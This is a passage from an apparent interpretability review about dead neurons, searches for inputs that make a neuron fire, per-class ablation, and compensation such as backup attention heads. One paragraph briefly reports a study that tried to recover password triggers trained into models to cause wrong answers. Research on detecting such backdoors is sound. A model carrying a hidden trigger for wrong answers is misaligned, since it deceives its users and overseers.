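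For gated neurons, researchers have to choose what counts as active. One option is to keep the ReLU rule and count positive values. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) applies this rule to the activation, on the grounds that gated units are "ReLU-like", and *Soft Reasoning* (2025) applies it to the gate alone. Both versions can count a neuron as inactive while it is writing to the stream. For example, if *g* · *x* is −1.28 and *w* · *x* is 10, Swish returns about −0.28 and the activation is about −2.8, so the neuron subtracts nearly three times its output vector from the stream.

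The size of a neuron's activation is a better criterion than its sign for deciding whether the neuron fired, but using size requires a cutoff. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treat positive and negative activations as two separate features and count a feature as on if it is among the largest in its layer, typically the top 50. In a 14,336-neuron layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that would leave more than 99% of neurons off at any token. A neuron can also drop out of the top 50 because others have grown larger, even if its own activation hasn't changed.

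Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the cutoff by its effect on model performance. At each token, they keep the largest activations that together make up a chosen share of the layer's total and set the rest to zero. They then find the highest proportion of zeros at which the model keeps 99% of its performance. That proportion varied considerably between tasks, so an activation that is negligible on one task may not be on another. The permitted 1% loss could also include a specialised neuron's entire contribution.

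*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a neuron as activated only if removing it changes the resulting embedding by more than a threshold. If other components compensate for a neuron's removal, it would count as inactive however strongly it fired, so this count can't distinguish it from a neuron that didn't fire.

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on whether dead neurons are specialists. It studied models trained with Muon, a popular method for updating weights. It counted a neuron as dead if its average activation was below 5% of the layer's median and a measure of how much further training would change its reading vectors was below 1% of the average. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons met both conditions, nearly all of them in the first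 ten layers. In the first layer of another model, Laguna-XS.2, 28% of neurons did.

Dewulf and colleagues then repeated the count on different kinds of text. In both models, over 99% of the neurons that were dead on one collection were dead on all four, which covered web pages, code and mathematics. They conclude that these neurons contribute little in general, rather than specialising in some type of data. They attribute the dead neurons to Muon, which can give persistently small updates to a neuron that already receives a weak training signal, so the neuron never recovers. When they trained their own models with a corrected method, the dead neurons disappeared.

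This is good evidence against specialisation in code or mathematics, but weaker evidence against specialisation in rarer triggers, which could be missing from all four collections. Even a trigger that is present may be too rare to raise a neuron's average activation much. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a million and almost zero on the rest. Its root-mean-square activation, the kind of average used here, is 0.01. If the layer's median is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.015, so the neuron meets the activation criterion for being dead. Dewulf and colleagues call the analysis of these models preliminary, partly because it is hard to tell after training whether a neuron is dead or has simply stopped changing.

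Studies also differ widely in how much text they use to call a neuron dead. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trains models with a penalty that pushes activations to zero, and counts a neuron as dead for a training step if it never fires during that step, which covers just over a million tokens. At the recommended setting, more than 30% of neurons were dead, but a neuron that fires about three times per million tokens on average could still be counted among them.

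*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens to judge whether features are dead, because rare features often looked dead in single batches. Its features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activations into a larger number of more specific features. It also measures how many features that were dead in one window fired in the next. The same check would work for the neurons of a finished model. If many neurons that are silent on one batch of text fire on the next, the first batch was too small.

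### Searching for inputs that make a neuron fire

The simplest way to look for missing inputs is to run the model on a larger and more varied corpus and rank the texts by activation. If a ReLU neuron never fires, every text has an activation of zero, but the researcher can rank the texts by the ReLU's input instead to find those that came closest to making it fire. If the neuron never fires in 500 million tokens, rather than 20 million, the rule-of-three upper bound on its firing rate falls to six per billion tokens, or about 1,100 firings in OPT's training corpus.

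Testing whether a single token is enough to make a neuron fire doesn't require a corpus, because a researcher can run each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in OPT's vocabulary through the model on its own. This approach does not extend much further, since there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens.

A researcher can also construct an input that activates a neuron strongly. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) start from eight random twelve-token prompts. For every position in a prompt, they use the derivative of the neuron's activation to estimate which replacement tokens would raise it most. They create 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed, run them through the model, and keep those that score best. The score is the neuron's activation minus a penalty for improbable text. They choose each of the eight prompts for the next round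 with a different weight on that penalty, so the search produces both natural and strange prompts. They repeat this for 300 rounds, with occasional restarts.

The search showed that one neuron in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, fires on "for example", "i.e." and the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues point out that finding the misspelling in ordinary text would require scanning a large data set. Some other prompts the search found, such as one containing "example f.ie.", would hardly ever occur. Such a prompt proves that a neuron can fire, but not that it does anything useful in practice.

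Failed searches of this kind are weak evidence. In sixty runs on the same neuron, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random starting prompts. ReLU neurons are harder to search because the derivative is zero wherever the neuron is silent, which gives the search no direction. The search has to target the value before the ReLU instead. Each run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so a single run for each of 25,000 silent neurons would take 58 days, and longer for a larger model. A corpus scan takes the same time however many neurons the researcher studies.

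In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested this method and two improved versions on 205 autoencoder features. The constructed prompts produced higher activations than the best corpus examples for about 95% of the features. However, the benchmark excluded features that fire on fewer than 0.001% of tokens. A feature at that limit would fire about 200 times in 20 million tokens, so the results are weak evidence about features that never fire in such a sample.

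Graham and colleagues also tried to recover passwords they had trained into models as triggers for wrong answers. About 5% of the generated prompts contained the password when it was a single token, and none did when it was two or three tokens long. A search that changes one token at a time gets no sign of progress if the model reacts only to the complete phrase. A neuron that fires only on an exact phrase would be similarly hard to find.

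The third approach is to read the neuron's input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a gated neuron's strong activations depend mainly on one direction in the stream. When *g* · *x* is large, Swish barely changes it, so the activation is close to (*g* · *x*) × (*w* · *x*). The product is large and positive when *x* points along *g* + *w*, and large and negative when *x* points along *g* − *w*. A researcher can compare these directions with the vectors for individual tokens. This works best in early layers, where the stream still resembles the input tokens. In later layers, a researcher can tell from the weights which vector would activate the neuron, but not which text would produce that vector.

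For a ReLU neuron, the weights can occasionally settle the matter. Such a neuron fires when *k* · *z* + *c* is above zero, where *z* is the normalised stream, *k* is its reading vector and *c* is a constant, with the learned parts of the normalisation folded into *k* and *c*. Normalisation limits the length of *z* to √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in the stream. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the neuron's input is at most

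|*k*| × √*d* + *c*.

If the neuron's maximum possible input, √*d*|*k*| + *c*, is negative, the neuron can never fire. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, *d* is 9,216 and √*d* is 96, so a neuron with |*k*| = 0.5 and *c* = −50 would have an input of at most 48 − 50 = −2. This limit holds for every text, even after any ablation earlier in the network, because the normalisation comes afterwards. Such a neuron can therefore be neither a dormant backup nor a specialist. Most inert neurons would probably not meet this condition, because the limit assumes a stream that lines up perfectly with *k*, which real text is unlikely to produce.

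### One unit, several apparent meanings

A neuron found to fire on one kind of input may also fire on others. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual units of BERT, an early Google language model. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

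Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four data sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this variation to the data. Each data set occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic, whatever the direction represents.

This study shows that a clear theme among a unit's top examples from one collection is poor evidence of what the unit does elsewhere. It doesn't show that MLP neurons change meaning from one data set to another, because the units it examined are entries in BERT's final sentence vector, and random directions in the same space produced patterns just as often. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related problem in MLP neurons, whose strongest activations tend to share a theme while their weaker ones are more mixed. A researcher who tests a neuron only on the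 theme of its top examples could miss an effect on other text.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by drawing examples from the Pile, a corpus that combines many smaller collections. The top examples for each neuron studied came from at least two of these collections. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

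## Ablating one neuron and scoring each kind of input separately

When a neuron fires on the evaluation set, a researcher can ablate it and measure the change in performance. Most studies average this change over all inputs. Scoring subsets of the inputs separately, such as individual image classes, languages or bands of word frequency, is more informative. In 2018, two groups studying image classifiers reached opposite conclusions largely because only one of them averaged over classes.

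### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a "unit" here means a feature map, which is one detector applied at every position in the image. They measured each unit's selectivity as

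(*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and *r* is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and recorded the change in test loss. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although the early layers accounted for most of that correlation. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could mislead researchers. They cautioned that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features that several classes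 share.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also scored each class separately. Their main example was AlexNet, an early image network, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Because all the classes are the same size, an overall drop of 0.2 points means a net loss of about 73 points summed across the 365 classes. These two classes lost 38 points between them.

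Many other units had effects like the bed unit's. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. But no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. A few classes also improved slightly after each removal, which offset some of the losses in the average.

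Both groups agree that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but they disagree about how well it predicts the largest drop in accuracy on any one class. Zhou and colleagues call it a good predictor. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, describe the relationship as weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, which means selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks. Scoring each class separately therefore finds specialised units that a researcher can't reliably pick out from their activations alone.

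### How large a drop would chance produce?

The worst-hit class is picked from 365, so a big drop in its accuracy could be due to chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. If Zhou and colleagues had used different images before and after the ablation, chance alone would typically have produced a largest drop of about 15 percentage points at 50% accuracy. They used the same images both times, which removes most of this noise.

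Some noise remains, because an ablation can flip answers without regard to class. Suppose that 2% of the 200 images in every class go from right to wrong and another 2% go from wrong to right. A class then loses four correct answers and gains four on average, but both numbers vary. The standard deviation of the difference is √(200 × 0.04), or 2.8 images, which is 1.4 percentage points. The largest of 365 such differences is typically about 2.9 standard deviations, so the worst-hit class would lose about 4 points by chance.

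Chance would produce a typical largest drop of 10 points only if the ablation flipped about 12% of images from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right, nearly a quarter of all answers, which seems unlikely for one unit. Zhou and colleagues report net changes in accuracy, not the number of flipped answers, so the exact chance level for each unit is unknown. The bed unit's 23-point drop is well beyond any plausible chance level, and the classes that lost accuracy are the ones where we would expect a bed detector to matter.

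As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one direction at a time in the rotated space, and again took the worst-hit class. Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. Because the worst-hit class was selected in both cases, this is good evidence that the specialisation is real. The comparison isn't perfect, since removing a unit also lowered overall accuracy slightly more, and when more answers flip, more of them can fall in one class by chance. A stricter baseline would keep each unit's flipped answers and shuffle them among the classes.

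The simplest remedy is to choose the units using one set of images and measure the damage on another. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) ranked units by their individual effect on each class in the training images, then removed the top 20 for that class and tested on held-out images. Accuracy at recognising the class fell to 53.0% on average, close to random guessing. A chance fit to the training images can't explain this drop, but the result is for groups of 20 units rather than single units.

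Another option is to choose the slice of inputs before running the experiment, which avoids picking out the worst-hit class afterwards. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of units that detect curves. If the network needs them, removing one should lower accuracy on images that contain round objects, and removing more selective units should cause larger drops.

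### Networks trained to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead of ablating units afterwards, adding a term to the loss that penalised the units' average selectivity. In one network, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. When they rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy fell in every network.

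These experiments show that networks can classify images well without selective units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective units it has learned. Training with the penalty lets the other units adapt, whereas ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it. AlexNet could perhaps have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but the trained network loses 15 points on bedrooms when that unit is removed.

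Some selective neurons may be left over from earlier in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked ResNet-50, an image network, as it learned. Class-selective neurons appeared in the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and single-neuron ablations showed that they mattered then. Their number later fell, and suppressing them late in training had little effect on final accuracy. If removing a selective neuron has no effect on its own class, the network may therefore have stopped relying on it, even if no other neuron compensates and the test data includes every kind of input the neuron responds to.

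Scoring each class separately can also miss compensation within a class if neurons are ablated one at a time. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes two units in a digit classifier that both help to recognise the digit six. Removing either one does little harm, even to accuracy on sixes, but removing both makes the network misread a large share of them.

### How an average dilutes a rare effect

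Unlike the images used to test a classifier, ordinary text isn't divided into labelled classes of convenient size, and the inputs that a neuron affects may be much rarer than one in 365. In the earlier example, removing a neuron adds 2 nats to the loss on one token in 100,000, and so only 0.00002 to the average. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) An increase of 2 nats divides the probability of the right token by *e*², or about 7.4, so a probability of 0.5 would fall to 0.07.

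The sample may contain no affected tokens. We expect one in 100,000 tokens, but the probability of finding none in that many is about 37%. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 tokens to reduce that probability to 5%.

Even when the sample contains an affected token, the average may not reveal the effect. Suppose the ablation also changes the loss on every other token by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. Over 100,000 tokens, the average of these changes has a standard error of about 0.00003 nats, which is larger than the effect we are looking for. We would need about 1.4 million tokens for the effect to be twice the standard error.

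On the affected token, the change is 2 nats, or 200 times the standard deviation of the noise. A researcher who lists the tokens with the largest changes would find it at the top. This method can detect a single affected token, even when too few tokens are affected for the average change to stand out from the noise on all the others.

Real changes in loss are less tidy than this, and a few tokens may change a lot for no interesting reason. The selection problem described for the 365 classes also applies here, with 100,000 candidates. The top of the list is therefore a source of hypotheses to test on new text. For instance, if the affected tokens seem to come from contracts, the researcher can collect more contracts and ablate the neuron again.

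Scoring each slice separately reduces the dilution without searching through single tokens. If all the affected tokens are in legal texts, and legal texts make up 1% of the sample, the average change on legal texts is 0.002 nats, a hundred times the overall figure. Splitting the text by the author's nationality would help little, because the affected tokens would still be spread thinly across every slice.

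An average can also hide effects that cancel. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the average change is zero. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this but makes dilution worse. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 have an average absolute size of about 0.008, roughly 400 times the 0.00002 that the rare effect contributes.

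### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) used the average absolute change to look for neurons that affect rare tokens. They replaced each neuron in a model's last MLP layer with its average activation, using 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. They scored only correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary.

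Ranking the neurons by influence gave a curve with three parts. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the top 1.7% of neurons formed a "plateau" of unusually high influence. The next 11% or so followed a power law, with influence proportional to rank^(−*κ*) for some constant *κ*. The influence of the remaining 87.4% fell faster than the power law and was negligible.

*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found that neurons' influence on common tokens followed a power law in their rank, with *κ* of about 1.84, so each doubling of rank divided influence by about 3.6. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons clearly had more influence than such a power law predicts. *Distributed Specialization* used a stricter definition of "rare", the bottom 15% by frequency, and again found a plateau for rare tokens only, made up of about 1% of neurons. The plateau appeared in both Pythia and GPT-2 models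 of several sizes.

The measure itself accounts for some of the difference between rare and common tokens. If an ablation lowers the right token's logit by a small amount *ε*, the loss rises by about (1 − *p*) × *ε*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The rise is 0.1*ε* when *p* is 0.9 and 0.99*ε* when *p* is 0.01, so the same ablation can raise the loss about ten times as much on a token that is hard to predict, as rare tokens often are. But if this raised every neuron's score by the same factor, it would shift the whole curve upwards without creating a plateau, so the plateau is better evidence of specialisation than the high scores are.

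Ablating neurons in the last MLP layer makes the results easier to interpret, because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it, so no later neuron or attention head can compensate. A small effect could still come from other neurons that promote the same token, because the loss hardly changes while that token's probability stays close to 1.

The other 87.4% of neurons may still matter for some rare tokens. A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has about a 78% chance of being absent from a sample of 25,088. *Distributed Specialization* also left out the very rarest tokens, because the results for them were inconsistent. The plateau neurons seem to specialise in a broad band of uncommon words, and the method would probably miss a neuron that matters for only one of them.

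In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and colleagues also found that the activations of plateau neurons vary together more than those of randomly chosen neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation was 72% of the number of plateau neurons, compared with 89% for random neurons. They argue that the plateau neurons nevertheless do not form separate modules, and that no special attention heads supply them with information. In Pythia-410M, removing the most influential head lowered the plateau neurons' activation by 7.8%, hardly more than the 7.1% for a random head, while removing all the heads in a layer lowered it by 42%.

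The evidence against modules is mixed. Modularity measures how strongly neurons divide into groups whose members are more closely related to each other than to other neurons. Liu found no difference in modularity between plateau neurons and random ones. In *Distributed Specialization*, however, plateau neurons had higher modularity in all five models, for example 0.39 against 0.17 in the smallest. The difference was statistically significant in only one model.

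If neurons work together in this way, removing one may understate what the group contributes. Liu acknowledges that ablation "may overlook distributed redundancy".

### Neurons for one language

Languages are good categories to score separately because they are easy to label and a model trained mostly on English sees little of the others. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia models for neurons whose activation indicates the language of a text. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other languages. If French made up 1% of an evaluation set, the overall loss would rise by less than 0.1%.

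In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by 0.2%. This effect is 40 times smaller than in the smaller model, and the larger model has about 44 times as many neurons. Several neurons in the larger model may perform the same function, or each may handle a narrower part of French. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models sometimes split a broad feature into finer ones. Ablating one neuron and scoring all French text together can't distinguish these possibilities.

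Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model in more detail. Fixing the neuron's activation at its average on English text raised the loss on German text by over 10%, and more than doubled it on a selected set of three-token German sequences. The neuron directly raises the logits of common German tokens. In addition, some neurons in later layers that complete common German sequences activate only if the German neuron is active.

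The same study found 229 neurons that could distinguish German from English well at some point in training. Removing just one of them usually had no noticeable effect on either language. Many were good detectors only briefly, early in training. Even the important German neuron could detect German before the model made much use of it. At an early checkpoint, removing it raised the loss on German by just 0.4%. So a neuron can carry information about a language while the rest of the model hardly uses that information.

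Later work on larger models also distinguishes a neuron's activity from its effect on the output. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared two ways of choosing neurons for a language in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. One picks neurons that activate mainly on that language. The other traces the model's output backwards through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed, then picks neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated on that language. They set each chosen group to zero, did the same to random groups of equal size for comparison, and measured accuracy on tests in three languages.

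| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activation | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random group of the same size | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese, chosen by activation | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Chinese, chosen by contribution | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
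| Random group of the same size | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by activation did not lower the model's score on Vietnamese, whereas removing those chosen by contribution lowered it by about 15 points. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can be active on a language without being necessary for it.

Their evidence for specialisation is less convincing. Questions in all three tests have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Removing the second group of Vietnamese neurons reduced the Vietnamese score to the level of guessing, but it also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English and two-thirds of it in Chinese. Removing the Chinese neurons chosen by contribution damaged Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing a random group damaged Chinese more than removing those neurons did. A researcher who tested only the target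 language would have missed the damage to the other languages.

Activation patterns may still be useful if the method considers more than high values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) also selects neurons that respond to a language with distinctively negative activations. The neurons that both this method and the older activation-based method selected had the most language-specific effects, followed by those that only the new method selected, then those that only the older method selected.

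### Contexts that no slice covers

Inputs can be divided much more finely than by language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) divided sentences by the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "match" or "light". In GPT-2, removing neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. A researcher who scored all the sentences together would have seen a smaller effect and could not have told that perplexity rose for only one meaning.

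A difference between slices is evidence of specialisation only within the data tested. A neuron that matters for German but not for English or French might also matter for Dutch or computer code. If it matters for none of the slices, the researcher still can't tell whether other neurons are compensating for its removal or it specialises in inputs missing from the data. Adding slices helps only if one of them contains those inputs.

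Some contexts are hard to anticipate. Gurnee and colleagues examined an early-layer neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that fires on many unrelated phrases. When they increased their sample from 300 million tokens to 10 billion, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

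## Ablating several components together

If removing a neuron has no effect on any slice of the data, other components may be compensating for it. To find out, a researcher has to ablate some of those components too. Most of the evidence on compensation in language models comes from doing this with attention heads or entire layers, not neurons. The best-studied case is the circuit in GPT-2 small that contains the Name Mover Heads.

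### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues generated sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" from 15 templates, varying the names, places and objects. The correct continuation is the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary", and GPT-2 small gives it a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. One simple way to find the correct name is to list the names so far, drop any that appears twice and output the one that remains.

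The circuit works in much the same way. Some heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the three Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far and copies mostly from the ones with the most weight. On average, the Name Movers put 59% of their weight on "Mary", and they raise its logit. Two Negative Name Mover Heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

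Wang and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again and chose eight as Backup Name Mover Heads. These eight had no other role in the circuit, and the effect of each now exceeded 2%.

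Of these eight heads, four behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". Two of the eight are in the same layer as the earliest Name Movers. Heads in a layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so removing the Name Movers can't have changed what these two write, and at most six of the eight can have changed their behaviour.

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single template, setting the heads to zero. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, which is a drop of 11%. They also recorded how much each group of heads added directly to the difference:

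| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

Removing the Name Movers took away 2.52. The eight backups restored 1.11 and the other heads 1.16, so the backups account for just under half of the compensation. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that after the ablation the Negative Name Movers pushed less against the right answer, and one of them began to push towards it, which accounts for part of the rest.

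The backups were already partly active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57. Removing one backup alone lowered the logit difference by about 0.05 on average.

Wang and colleagues suspected, without direct evidence, that the compensation came from dropout. This training method randomly switches off parts of a network at each step so that the network learns not to depend on any one part.

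### Whole layers in a model trained without dropout

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts from Counterfact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. For each attention layer and each MLP layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured the total effect.

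The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in late layers, which have few layers after them to compensate.

To find the cause, McGrath and colleagues remeasured the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its severed heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less.

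When early layers were ablated, later attention layers did more of the compensating, but when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, nearly all of it came from MLP layers. Layer 23's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, but even there it restored only about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues' result shows that compensation can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have contributed to compensation in GPT-2 small. They tentatively suggest that training itself sometimes damages components, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

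### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating whole layers on factual prompts tests large components on a narrow range of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In several model families, downstream components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

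The amount that later components restored varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they restored almost nothing, and sometimes more than the ablated head had contributed, so that the ablation improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these were not clearly related to how much the logit changed when Rushing and Nanda ablated the head. They suggest that compensation may be nearly complete for some heads like this one.

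Pythia-1B also showed compensation for heads in its last layer, even though no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Only the final normalisation could be responsible. It divides the residual stream by a scale *S*, which is proportional to the stream's length. If the ablation changes the scale to *S*′, the logit of the correct token changes by

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

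Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

How often the normalisation scale shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the tokens studied with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda's estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect is rough. On each token, they divided the repair from normalisation by the direct effect, then raised negative results to zero and capped the rest at 100%.

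The same arithmetic applies to a neuron. A neuron usually adds less to the residual stream than a head does, so removing it changes the scale less, but its direct effect is also smaller. Normalisation could therefore restore a similar proportion of the lost effect.

Individual neurons also compensated. Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron in that layer that compensated most. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The result fits the view that some compensation occurs because components that counteract the ablated one do so less once it is gone.

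On more than 40% of the tokens studied in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The most helpful neurons changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. A researcher who averaged over all the text might therefore overlook all of these neurons.

Rushing and Nanda also found that the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small, which act as backups on Wang and colleagues' sentences, sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation. Whether such a head counts as dormant therefore depends on the evaluation set, as it does for a specialised neuron.

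One explanation is that several heads can respond to the same signal in the residual stream. Under what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves on the current guess at the next token, so a later head moves the name only if an earlier one hasn't already done so. Giving the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read made them start moving names, which supports this explanation.

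However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that later components don't seem to compensate for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has just appeared again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "B" next.

### Ranking components by how much their effect grows

Wang and colleagues found the backups by measuring direct effects on a particular pair of names. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, doesn't need to know the right answer. It ranks components by how much their effects grow after the researcher removes a chosen primary set:

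1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure the size of the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and measure the size of the further change.
5. Subtract the size found in step 2 from the size found in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

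To measure the size of a change, Gong and colleagues use the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives to the tokens:

size = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)².

Here *v*ᵢ is the change in token *i*'s logit, *p*ᵢ is its probability and *v̄* is the weighted average change. Subtracting the average is necessary because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. The result is then averaged over the prompts.

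Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, and removing a head lowers the logit for "Mary" by 0.1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The size of the effect is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.0025. If removing the head after the primary set lowers the same logit by 0.5, the size is 0.0625, and the head's score is the difference, 0.06. A head whose removal lowers the logit by 0.5 in both cases scores zero, however important it is.

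In GPT-2 small, the primary set was the three Name Movers, which left 141 heads as candidates. Gong and colleagues used ROC-AUC to measure how well the ranking recovered the eight known backups. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard measure computed on the intact model, which estimates each head's effect from derivatives, scored 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603. Eight backups and 133 other heads give 1,064 pairs of a backup and another head. Conditional co-ablation put about 63 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 356 for the derivative measure. Its ranking was less accurate at the top, where only four of the first eight heads and about six of the first twenty were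 known backups.

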